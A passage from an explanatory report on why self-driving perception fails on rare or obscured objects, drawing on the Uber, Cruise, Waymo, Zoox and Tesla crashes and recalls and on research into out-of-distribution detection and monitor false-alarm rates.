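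Uber changed all of this except the treatment of "other" objects, for which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records no specific change. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed. It no longer withheld braking in an emergency, and it would brake to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

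When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This is encouraging, but it was Uber's own test on a crash its engineers had already studied. The software also had other changes, and it labelled her correctly, so the test does not show how well keeping an object's history works when the label is wrong. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

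### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

In San Francisco on 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. As the bus pulled out from a stop, the car detected both sections, and then the rear section hid the front one. The bus slowed shortly afterwards.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the front's predicted movement rather than to what the rear was actually doing. The car had detected and labelled the object correctly but predicted its movement wrongly, and it braked too late.

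The Uber software had discarded useful history, whereas Cruise's relied too heavily on an outdated inference even though it had a direct view of the part of the bus it was about to hit. Keeping history is therefore not always safer, and a tracker needs a rule for when new measurements should override that history.

Cruise installed new software across its fleet within two days and said its tests indicated that the same error would not recur. It did not publish how it had changed the prediction. Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. But the version that caused the error had been in use for only ten weeks, since 12 January, so the fleet's overall record is weak evidence of how safe that version was.

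Waymo had a similar problem in Phoenix that December, when two of its cars hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The cars had detected the pickup, but Waymo told NHTSA in its recall filing that its software had predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because the two trucks were facing different directions.

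The direction a vehicle faces is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but this one was travelling backwards. The second collision shows that two cars running the same software can make the same mistake for the same reason, whereas a second human driver would not normally repeat the first one's misjudgement. Waymo updated the software on its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February 2024.

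### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without a passenger was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. The poles in the alley stood at road level, not behind a kerb. Waymo said that the software had given the pole a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do, and that the map did not show a hard edge between the pole and the road.

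A car needs some estimate of this kind because it shouldn't brake hard for a plastic bag. The car had detected the pole, but the description passed to the planner made it seem harmless to hit. Of the five errors, this is closest to a wrong label, although the name of the object was not the problem. Waymo corrected the score for poles and similar objects and added the hard edges to its map.

### A frontal collision classed as a side impact

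The most serious of the four later cases also involved a map error. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the crash in a partly redacted report that Cruise (2024) released together with a law firm's investigation. The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly as she crossed in front of it and into the Nissan's lane. Its software checked whether she or the Nissan would enter its path, but not whether they might collide with each other. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and it sent a braking command about half a second after she landed.

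Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the robotaxi had to start braking by the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. That left no time to react to her landing, but about two seconds to react to the Nissan hitting her. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had responded to the first impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported. Koopman (2024) is more critical, arguing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a pedestrian stranded in traffic, and then struck a few feet away, gave the software ample reason to slow down.

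After the first impact, the software tracked the woman only intermittently. According to Koopman's timeline, it lost track of her 2 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, though it occasionally labelled her correctly until 0.3 seconds before that collision. The robotaxi braked because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied, which didn't require identifying what was there. By then she was low and close to the front of the robotaxi, where the bodywork blocked much of the lidar's view.

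Cruise had designed its cars to stay put after some collisions and pull out of traffic after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact. The tracked position did not match the woman's actual position, and the software recorded a side impact. It therefore began to pull the car over instead of making an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after coming to rest and reached 7.7 mph. The body of the woman underneath resisted the movement and made a wheel slip, and the software eventually stopped the car because the wheel speeds differed. It did not identify a person under the car. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them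 but did not label or track them.

This second movement was mainly the result of a tracking error, followed by a bad action, because the software had the pedestrian's position wrong. The unsteady labelling that did so much harm in Tempe played no part. Exponent points out that Cruise's software responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. The treatment of the pedestrian's legs comes close to another of the five errors, in which an object is detected but discarded.

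Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the remedy as an update to the software that detects collisions and selects the response. This changes what the car does after a collision, but does not address its failure to anticipate this one. Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman would also have the car wait for a remote operator's approval before moving again in such a situation. In San Francisco, the remote staff connected when the car was already pulling over.

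### Are these planning failures?

All of these systems detected the object before they hit it, so the fault might seem to lie in planning rather than perception. One test is to imagine giving each planner an accurate description of the scene, with the rest of the software unchanged.

In Tempe, that description would have included a person walking towards the car's lane at a steady speed. Her predicted path would have crossed the car's, so the software would have changed its plan while the car still had plenty of room to brake. The Waymo car would presumably not have pulled over into the pole if its software had scored the pole as solid. With an accurate position for the woman in San Francisco, Cruise's software should have recorded a frontal collision and kept the car where it was. The objection fails in these three cases because the planner was working from a description with an error that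 affected its decision.

Cruise's car apparently had good information about the rear of the bus but still predicted the wrong movement, and Waymo described its own error with the pickup as one of prediction. Both can fairly be called prediction failures if perception covers only what is there now. Uber's one-second delay was a planning decision by any definition.

Either better labelling or better planning could have prevented the death in Tempe, because the harm arose from how the modules worked together. The prediction rules worked only if labels rarely changed, and the labelling software did not guarantee that they would. A planner that slowed down whenever something in the road ahead kept changing its label would have had several seconds to do so.

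This kind of fault is easy to miss when developers test the modules separately. If a test checked only whether the perception software detected an object, the software would have passed in Tempe from 5.6 seconds before impact. Given clean, consistently labelled tracks, the planner would probably have braked for the pedestrian in time. To find the problem, Uber would have had to run both modules together on an object whose label kept changing.

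## Why do perception networks fail on rare or unseen inputs?

The pedestrian in Tempe was pushing a bicycle. Uber's software had labels for pedestrians and bicyclists, but neither described her well. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data used to train the network, and a person pushing a bicycle may well have been out-of-distribution for Uber's network.

An input can differ from the training data in several ways. A sofa on the motorway is a rare object and probably has no label. An overturned truck is a familiar object in a rare state. A pickup travelling backwards behind a tow truck is a rare combination of familiar things, as was the pedestrian in Tempe. In fog or glare, the object may be ordinary but the sensor data are poor. A new label would help with the sofa but not with a truck in fog, so a good result on one kind of unusual input is weak evidence of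 good performance on the others.

### A fixed list of labels

For each region of an image, the last layer of a typical detector produces one raw score per label. The softmax formula turns these scores into shares:

share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose the list contains only background, truck and car, and a region gets scores of 5, 3 and 2. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 175.9. The shares are 84% for background, 11% for truck and 4% for car. The truck's 11% would fall below most confidence thresholds, so the software would report nothing.

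The shares always add up to 100%, so if the region contains a boat that has fallen off a trailer, the formula still divides the full 100% among background, truck and car. The shares also depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −5, −7 and −8 produce the same shares as 5, 3 and 2. If all the scores drop by the same amount because the region resembles nothing in the training data, the shares stay the same.

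Some detectors score each label separately instead of using softmax, so every score can be low, but they can still give high scores to unknown objects. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors trained on the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with objects outside that list. Faster R-CNN, which uses softmax with a background label, responded to elephants with "cow" at 0.96 and "horse" at 0.93. RetinaNet, which scores each label separately, still produced "cow" at 0.77. Dhamija and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect a background label to absorb every unknown object, because no training set can contain examples of everything outside the list.

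Labelling the elephant as a cow counts as an error in this test, because a detector should ignore objects it was not trained to find. For a car, however, ignoring the elephant would be much worse than mislabelling it, because with the wrong label the planner still receives a large object in the right place.

### Unlabelled objects become background

Because training lowers the object scores wherever annotators drew no box, it can also teach a network to ignore an object. The error that training reduces is called the loss:

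loss = −ln(share given to the correct label)

In the example above, if an annotator has drawn a truck box around the region, the loss is −ln(0.11), or about 2.2. If nobody has drawn a box, the correct label is background and the loss is only about 0.17. Training then pushes each raw score in proportion to the gap between its target share (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others) and its actual share:

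| | Background | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator drew a truck box | −0.84 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| No box | +0.16 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

If the region contains a mattress and the label list has no category for it, the annotator leaves it unmarked and the "no box" row applies. Even if the network's output for the mattress initially leaned slightly towards "truck", training on each such frame moves it closer to "empty road".

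A network's response to an object that never appears in its training data is hard to predict, but if the object appears without a label, the network learns to treat it as background. Adding more footage can make this worse if annotators keep using the same list of object classes.

It is not clear what should count as an object, which complicates the obvious remedy of having annotators mark every one. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises the question of whether a car's tyres are objects. An annotator would also have to decide about leaves, puddles and manhole covers.

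In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how badly road detectors handled objects outside the usual labels. They collected 1,500 real driving scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, containing 5,937 unusual objects that blocked or were about to block a possible path of the car. More than 90% of these objects belonged to categories that driving datasets commonly leave out, such as dogs and strollers. The researchers then tested standard detectors trained on three driving datasets.

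The best result was an average recall of 12.8%, from a RetinaNet trained on the BDD100K dataset. The same detector reached 40.4% on BDD100K's own validation images. Average recall is a strict measure because it averages over increasingly tight requirements for how closely the reported box must match the real one. With the most lenient requirement, the detector found 23.2% of the objects. This test ignored labels, so a dog labelled as a pedestrian still counted as found.

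The detector's average recall was still well below its usual level, at 27.5%, on unusual objects from common categories, such as odd-looking trucks and cyclists, so missing labels were not the only cause.

For most of CODA's scenes, however, Li and colleagues used a strong detector to remove objects that it could already find, so the results do not show how often a detector misses things in ordinary driving. Most of the objects were traffic cones, barriers and similar items. Autoware's BEVFusion has labels for cones and barriers, so a detector with more labels might do considerably better on CODA. Among the three training datasets, BDD100K had the most labels and produced the best results.

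### Cues that usually go together

Nearly every truck in a driving dataset is upright, on its wheels and on a road. During training, a network can reduce its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, whether that feature makes something a truck or just usually accompanies one. A truck lying on its side lacks several of these features at once, so the network may fail to recognise it.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how much image classification depends on an object's pose. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background. Inception-v3, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, labelled 83.23% of the images correctly when the objects appeared in common views. When the objects were placed at random positions, distances and rotations, the classifier labelled only 3.09% of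 the images correctly for the median object. Rotating an object by about 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could be enough to cause an error.

The 3% figure comes from random rotations, which often show a bus from below or standing on its nose, so it does not estimate how often the classifier would fail on the road. Confusing two similar vehicles also counts as an error, because the classifier chooses among 1,000 labels. Its confidence scores gave some indication of errors, with a median of 0.41 for correct labels and 0.21 for wrong ones. But 75.5% of the poses that fooled the classifier also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

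Context is another such cue. Alcorn and colleagues chose a plain background because earlier studies had found that classifiers can sometimes name an object that has been removed from a photograph, using only its surroundings. A network that relies on surroundings will do well on most test images but may fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual place.

People can also exploit learned cues on purpose, by marking a road sign so that a network mislabels it while a person can still read it easily. Pavlitska and colleagues cite demonstrations of printed-patch attacks on several driving perception systems. They suggest that this weakness may come from how networks draw boundaries between labels, and that better training may not fully fix it. The attacks are good evidence that networks use fine surface patterns that people ignore, but poor evidence of how networks behave in ordinary traffic,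 because an attacker searches for a pattern that works.

### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network gives high scores to inputs that are extreme enough, even though they are unlike anything in its training.

A ReLU network is built from weighted sums and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters an outermost region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the scores grow linearly with the multiplier.

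If truck and car are the only two labels and the network scores truck 1 point higher, softmax gives truck a probability of 73%. If the input is scaled up fivefold and the lead grows to 5 points, the probability rises to 99.3%, even though the input is no more like a truck than before. A lead of 10 points gives 99.995%.

The theorem states that a network's confidence in one label approaches 100% as the input moves further out in almost any direction of the input space. It requires that no two labels have identical linear weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, and that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to camera images and does not prove that a network will be confident about a sofa.

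The result still matters for images because it shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence does fall in a different type of network, whose scores depend on how close the input is to stored training examples. Far from those examples, the shares become nearly equal.

A detector can assign a high probability to "background" when it processes an unfamiliar object. A confidence threshold does not help in this case, because there is no object score high enough to keep.

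### How do current detectors and large models compare?

Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Inception-v3 are old designs, so these experiments show the problem as it was several years ago. Newer detectors with a fixed label list still seem to have much of this problem. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested Faster R-CNN and two more recent designs, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They trained the detectors on either everyday photographs or BDD100K, then ran them on 7,767 images containing only objects from other categories. They also added methods for flagging unfamiliar objects, but these can only work on objects that the detector has already drawn a box around.

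The combined systems found about 14% of the new objects that resembled the training categories, as a fox resembles a dog, and flagged them as unknown. They did so for only about 3% of the very different objects, or 9% with the better flagging methods. The detectors failed to detect most of the very different objects. Similar objects were easier to find but also more likely to be given a familiar label, as Dhamija's elephants were.

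The driving-trained detectors may have done badly partly because the test images were web photographs rather than street scenes. Montoya and colleagues also point out that the detectors would probably have found more objects with a lower confidence threshold.

Developers train open-vocabulary detectors on very large collections of images and text, and the user types in what to look for. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several such detectors on 179 street images, each with one labelled obstacle, such as a toy or an animal. All the detectors used a threshold of 0.1.

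| Detector | Prompt | Obstacles missed (of 179) | Other boxes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 142 | 680 |
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 25 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO | "object on the street" | 17 | 2,033 |
| Grounding DINO | "something on the street" | 79 | 2,400 |
| YOLO-World | "object" | 157 | 0 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 46 | 197 |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 14% of the obstacles, the kind of input that older detectors handled worst, while Faster R-CNN missed 79%. Grounding DINO also produced more than ten other boxes per image, although many of these may have been real things, such as parked cars, that the dataset does not label. Changing the prompt to "something", which means almost the same to a person, more than quadrupled its misses.

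Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to add thousands of unusual objects to the same scenes. An object's position affected whether the models detected it more than its category did, and in some scenes the models missed objects almost regardless of category. These models may therefore rely more on where an object is than on what it is.

*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that even open-vocabulary detectors for lidar data can only assign labels from a list that the user supplies. To have a mattress labelled, the user must think to list "mattress" in advance or rely on a vague word like "object".

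Large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have become much better at recognising objects in unusual poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and models rotated objects and asked them to choose between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The best network trained only for vision scored 70.1%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

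About half of the rotated images had already fooled another network, which made the test harder for networks in general. On the rest, the best vision-only network scored 82%. Each image showed one object clearly and without a background, so recognising it was easier than finding it in traffic. The versions of Claude and GPT-4 in the same test did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, so size alone doesn't explain Gemini's result. All these models are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

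Degraded sensing is a separate problem. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to score how hazardous road scenes were, and then degraded the images in various ways. Most kinds of degradation made the model miss hazards, while covering part of the image caused false alarms. Some kinds changed the hazard decision even though CLIP's internal representation of the image shifted only modestly.

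### Do more data and larger models remove the problem?

The best argument for scale is that an object can be rare on roads and common elsewhere. The web has millions of pictures of sofas, for example, though few driving datasets contain one. *2COOOL* (2025), a proposal for a workshop on unlabelled road hazards, suggests that a model with broad knowledge of this kind might identify an object that nobody labelled in driving data. Grounding DINO's results on street obstacles and Gemini's on rotated objects support this.

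Pictures on the web, however, tend to show sofas close up and in living rooms, whereas a car has to detect one on the road from far away. If a camera covers 90 degrees and the software shrinks the image to 704 pixels across, as Autoware's BEVFusion does, a sofa 2 metres wide at 100 metres spans only about 7 pixels. The obstacles in Mütze's test each covered at least 3,000 pixels, about the area of a 55-by-55 square, so good results on them do not show that the model would detect the sofa in time for the car to stop.

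*Vision and Language* (2026) warns that large language models can be too slow or expensive to run as often as a real-time planner needs. Smaller or faster models may solve this, but results from a large model may not hold for them.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether broad training helps a car drive. It takes real driving scenes at speeds of 5 to 40 km/h, inserts a pedestrian or a stationary car into the path the vehicle actually drove, and compares each model's planned path with and without the object. All six models tested started from large pretrained language or video models, and two were later versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo.

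An ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images, yet four of the six models barely changed their plans. The two Alpamayo models reacted more, but even in their best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were unsafe. A real car would replan several times before impact, so it would not necessarily have crashed in 62% of cases.

When the hazard was a pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' written explanations usually included it, so the models failed mostly in acting on it. But Alpamayo 1.5 described the stationary car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to expect vehicles ahead to be moving. A car standing in a lane is a rare combination of familiar things, and large-scale training did not make the models recognise it reliably.

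Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained ReCogDrive, one of the four weak models, on edited scenes. It then braked much better, including for objects that were not in the new training data and in real, unedited scenes, with almost no loss in normal driving performance. In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues had added strange poses of their 30 objects to a classifier's training data, but found little benefit for other objects with the same labels. Large pretrained models may be better at generalising from a few added examples, though the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

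This evidence suggests that engineers can often repair a weakness once they know about it, and that larger models may make the repair easier. It does not show that scale solves the problem, because engineers still have to find the weakness first, and the usual tests may not reveal it. Models of this kind had achieved leading results on standard driving benchmarks, which consist mostly of uneventful driving.

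## Can a system notice that it is not seeing reliably?

The usual proposal for dealing with undiscovered weaknesses is a monitor, software that runs alongside the network and raises an alarm when the network's output looks unreliable.

The planner needs a warning when the perception output is wrong. A monitor can't check for errors directly, because it would need a correct description of the road, which the car could use in place of the output. Most monitors therefore estimate something easier, either whether the input is unlike the training data or whether something such as glare or dirt has impaired the sensor.

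### Scores, distances and disagreement

The simplest monitor flags any prediction whose highest softmax share is below, say, 60%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, after finding that this share tends to be lower for inputs that the network misclassifies or that are unlike its training data. The monitor needs no extra computation, but it misses any error made with high confidence, such as the elephant that Faster R-CNN labelled "cow" at 0.96.

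The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Take two image regions with different raw scores for background, truck and car:

| Raw scores | Softmax shares | Sum of exponentials | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 175.9 | −5.17 |
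| 1, −1, −2 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 3.22 | −1.17 |

The two regions have identical softmax shares, but the second region's energy is 4 points higher because each of its scores is 4 points lower. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a monitor with a cut-off of −3 would flag the second region and accept the first. Liu and colleagues tested this on a classifier of small photographs, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted was 18 percentage points lower with energy than with softmax.

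Energy helps only if unfamiliar objects produce weak scores. A network trained on images with many unlabelled mattresses may give "background" a strong score for another one, and the energy will then look normal. For the extreme inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the top score can keep growing, so an input would look more familiar as it becomes stranger.

Another method uses features, the numbers a network computes for each region before its last layer. The monitor measures the distance in feature space from a region to the nearest training example or to the average for each label. Distances to the average are usually adjusted for the normal spread. If trucks average 10 on some feature with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away and suspicious, but with a standard deviation of 8 it would be only one away. The method can miss unfamiliar objects because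 training rewards features that separate the labels used in training. A network that learned to tell trucks from cars may have no feature on which a sofa has an unusual value.

A monitor can also compare several networks trained from different random starting points. If they give "truck" shares of 90%, 55% and 20%, at least some of them must be unreliable. Running several networks multiplies the computation needed, and networks trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs. Even two networks with different designs often failed on the same rotated objects in Alcorn and colleagues' tests.

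All of these methods can work on a whole image or on one detected box, but a monitor that checks only boxes misses every object the detector did not box, as in Montoya and colleagues' tests. A pixel-level anomaly map avoids this by scoring every pixel, so an unfamiliar object should appear as a bright patch on the road. Some methods compute the map from energy or softmax scores. In others, engineers paste unrelated objects into street scenes and train the network to mark those objects as unknown.

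### What the road-anomaly benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks have shaped research on these maps. Lost and Found (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) contains 112 stereo video sequences of German roads on which researchers placed small obstacles, such as crates and toys. It has 2,104 annotated frames and 37 types of obstacle.

Fishyscapes (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) has one part with real obstacles from Lost and Found and another with objects digitally pasted into ordinary street scenes. The first part leaves out the Lost and Found sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because standard networks already have labels for these. That makes sense for a test of unfamiliar objects, but it means this part doesn't test whether a system detects those hazards, which a car must also avoid.

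SegmentMeIfYouCan (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) also has two parts. One has 100 images with an anomaly anywhere in the scene, such as an animal or a strange vehicle, and the other has 327 images with obstacles on the road.

The benchmarks usually report average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, and a false-alarm rate. To measure the false-alarm rate, evaluators lower the threshold until the method flags 95% of the anomalous pixels, then calculate the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the softmax baseline had a false-alarm rate of about 72% for anomalies and 17% for road obstacles. By 2024, *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, by Delić, Grcić and Šegvić, reported rates of about 2% and 0.2%. Newer methods may do better.

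This is real progress, but the 0.2% is a share of pixels, not scenes. If the road fills a million pixels of an image, 0.2% of them is 2,000, about as many as in a 45-by-45 square. These pixels would be easy to filter out if they were scattered along the edges of lane markings, but they would look like an obstacle if they formed one patch.

Counting pixels also gives large objects more weight. A map could flag 95% of the anomalous pixels and still miss every distant crate. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also counts objects, checking how well each flagged patch overlaps a real obstacle. But all three benchmarks consist mainly of scenes chosen or built to include something odd, so they don't show how often a monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary driving.

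### One right alarm in a thousand

Suppose that one scene in 100,000 contains an unfamiliar obstacle, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes. In 10 million scenes there are 100 obstacles, of which it catches 95. It also raises 99,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in a thousand.

If a scene is one second of driving, the car meets an unfamiliar obstacle about once in 28 hours, while the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 seconds. Catching all 100 obstacles instead of 95 would hardly change the result. Only a much lower false-alarm rate would:

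| False-alarm rate per scene | False alarms in 10 million scenes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

The one-in-100,000 figure is an assumption. Unfamiliar obstacles might be ten times as common on some roads. Each alarm there would be about ten times as likely to be right, but with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 99 in 100 alarms would still be false.

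### Repeated frames and a gentler response

A car sees the same stretch of road many times as it approaches, so it could wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor would still catch 0.95³, or 86%, of the obstacles. About 90% of alarms would then be correct. At ten frames per second, the third frame comes only 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 70 mph travels about 6 metres in that time.

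But the errors are not independent. A patch of fresh tar that looks odd in one frame will probably look odd in the next. If only a tenth of the false alarms persist like this, about 10,000 remain, and the share of alarms that are correct drops back to about 1%. Waiting longer helps more than counting frames, because the view changes as the car gets closer, but it also uses up stopping distance.

The car can also respond in proportion to the evidence. An alarm that is right once in a thousand times doesn't justify emergency braking, which has dangers of its own. In March 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled some of its software. According to NHTSA, Zoox said the software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard", raising the risk of a rear-end collision.

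Easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive. Slowing from 25 to 22 metres per second shortens the 45-metre stopping distance in the earlier truck example to about 35 metres. The monitor could also lower the detector's threshold in the suspicious part of the image, or have another sensor check for something solid there. Even a weak alarm is useful for choosing which recordings to send to annotators, because a false alarm wastes only a little of their time. It works poorly as a warning to a Level 2 driver, who soon learns to ignore a chime that sounds every 100 seconds.

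### Tesla's visibility monitor

Poor visibility should be easier to monitor than unfamiliar objects because it is much more common. NHTSA described sun glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common when it wrote to Tesla in November 2024. If one scene in 100 had poor visibility, and the same monitor caught 95% of those scenes and raised false alarms in 1% of the others, about half of its alarms would be correct.

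NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system for detecting poor camera visibility works. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and follows a route on ordinary streets and highways. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver.

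NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. One killed a pedestrian, as ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

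NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges that FSD's monitor fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are concerns rather than a finding of a defect, and an engineering analysis can still end without a recall.

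A late warning may not leave the driver enough time to stop. At 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react travels about 62 metres before braking and about another 70 while stopping, assuming the same braking as before. A useful warning would therefore have to come more than 130 metres before the obstacle. In thick fog neither the camera nor the driver can see that far, so the monitor has to react to the fog itself, before any obstacle appears.

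Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

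Much of Tesla's side of the case is confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publication would help competitors and let hostile people smear its brand. Land Line reported in *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

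On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in camera images. This seems to mean giving the network raw sensor readings instead of a processed picture. Doing so could well preserve contrast that processing throws away, but it cannot recover light that dust or fog has blocked.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also defended the removal of radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages, published by the site's editor, in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined result worse. Ordinary radar does struggle with stopped vehicles, but a moving vehicle hidden by dust or glare is closer to the case it handles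 best.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, notes that Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert itself in 2024, turning it from red to yellow and removing its chime. Frequent false alarms are one possible reason, but we can't tell without the monitor's error counts, which NHTSA has also requested. The agency set a deadline of 12 August. The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

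### A robotaxi in the smoke

An automated driving system has no driver to warn, so it has to choose a response itself. On 20 June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had put out cones. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries.

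Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says that in certain situations the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The recall covered 105 vehicles running software released since 23 April. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software to the fleet on 15 July. It said its review had found no other event of this kind.

Zoox described the update as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect smoke, but the section on the cause is blank in the report. The software may have missed the smoke, or detected it and treated it as harmless. The second error is easy to make, because a car that stopped for every cloud of steam or exhaust would brake needlessly in cities in winter. This recall, for software that reacted too little, came within about sixteen months of the 2025 recall for software that reacted too much.

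More sensors would not necessarily have solved this problem. Zoox's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. Smoke reflects lidar's laser pulses, while radar mostly passes through it, so a car might correctly conclude that there is nothing solid in the smoke and still be wrong to enter. There may also be firefighters and hoses on the road. The head of NHTSA told robotaxi companies that the agency had documented multiple cases of their cars driving into active emergency scenes, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

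### Unusual, impaired or wrong?

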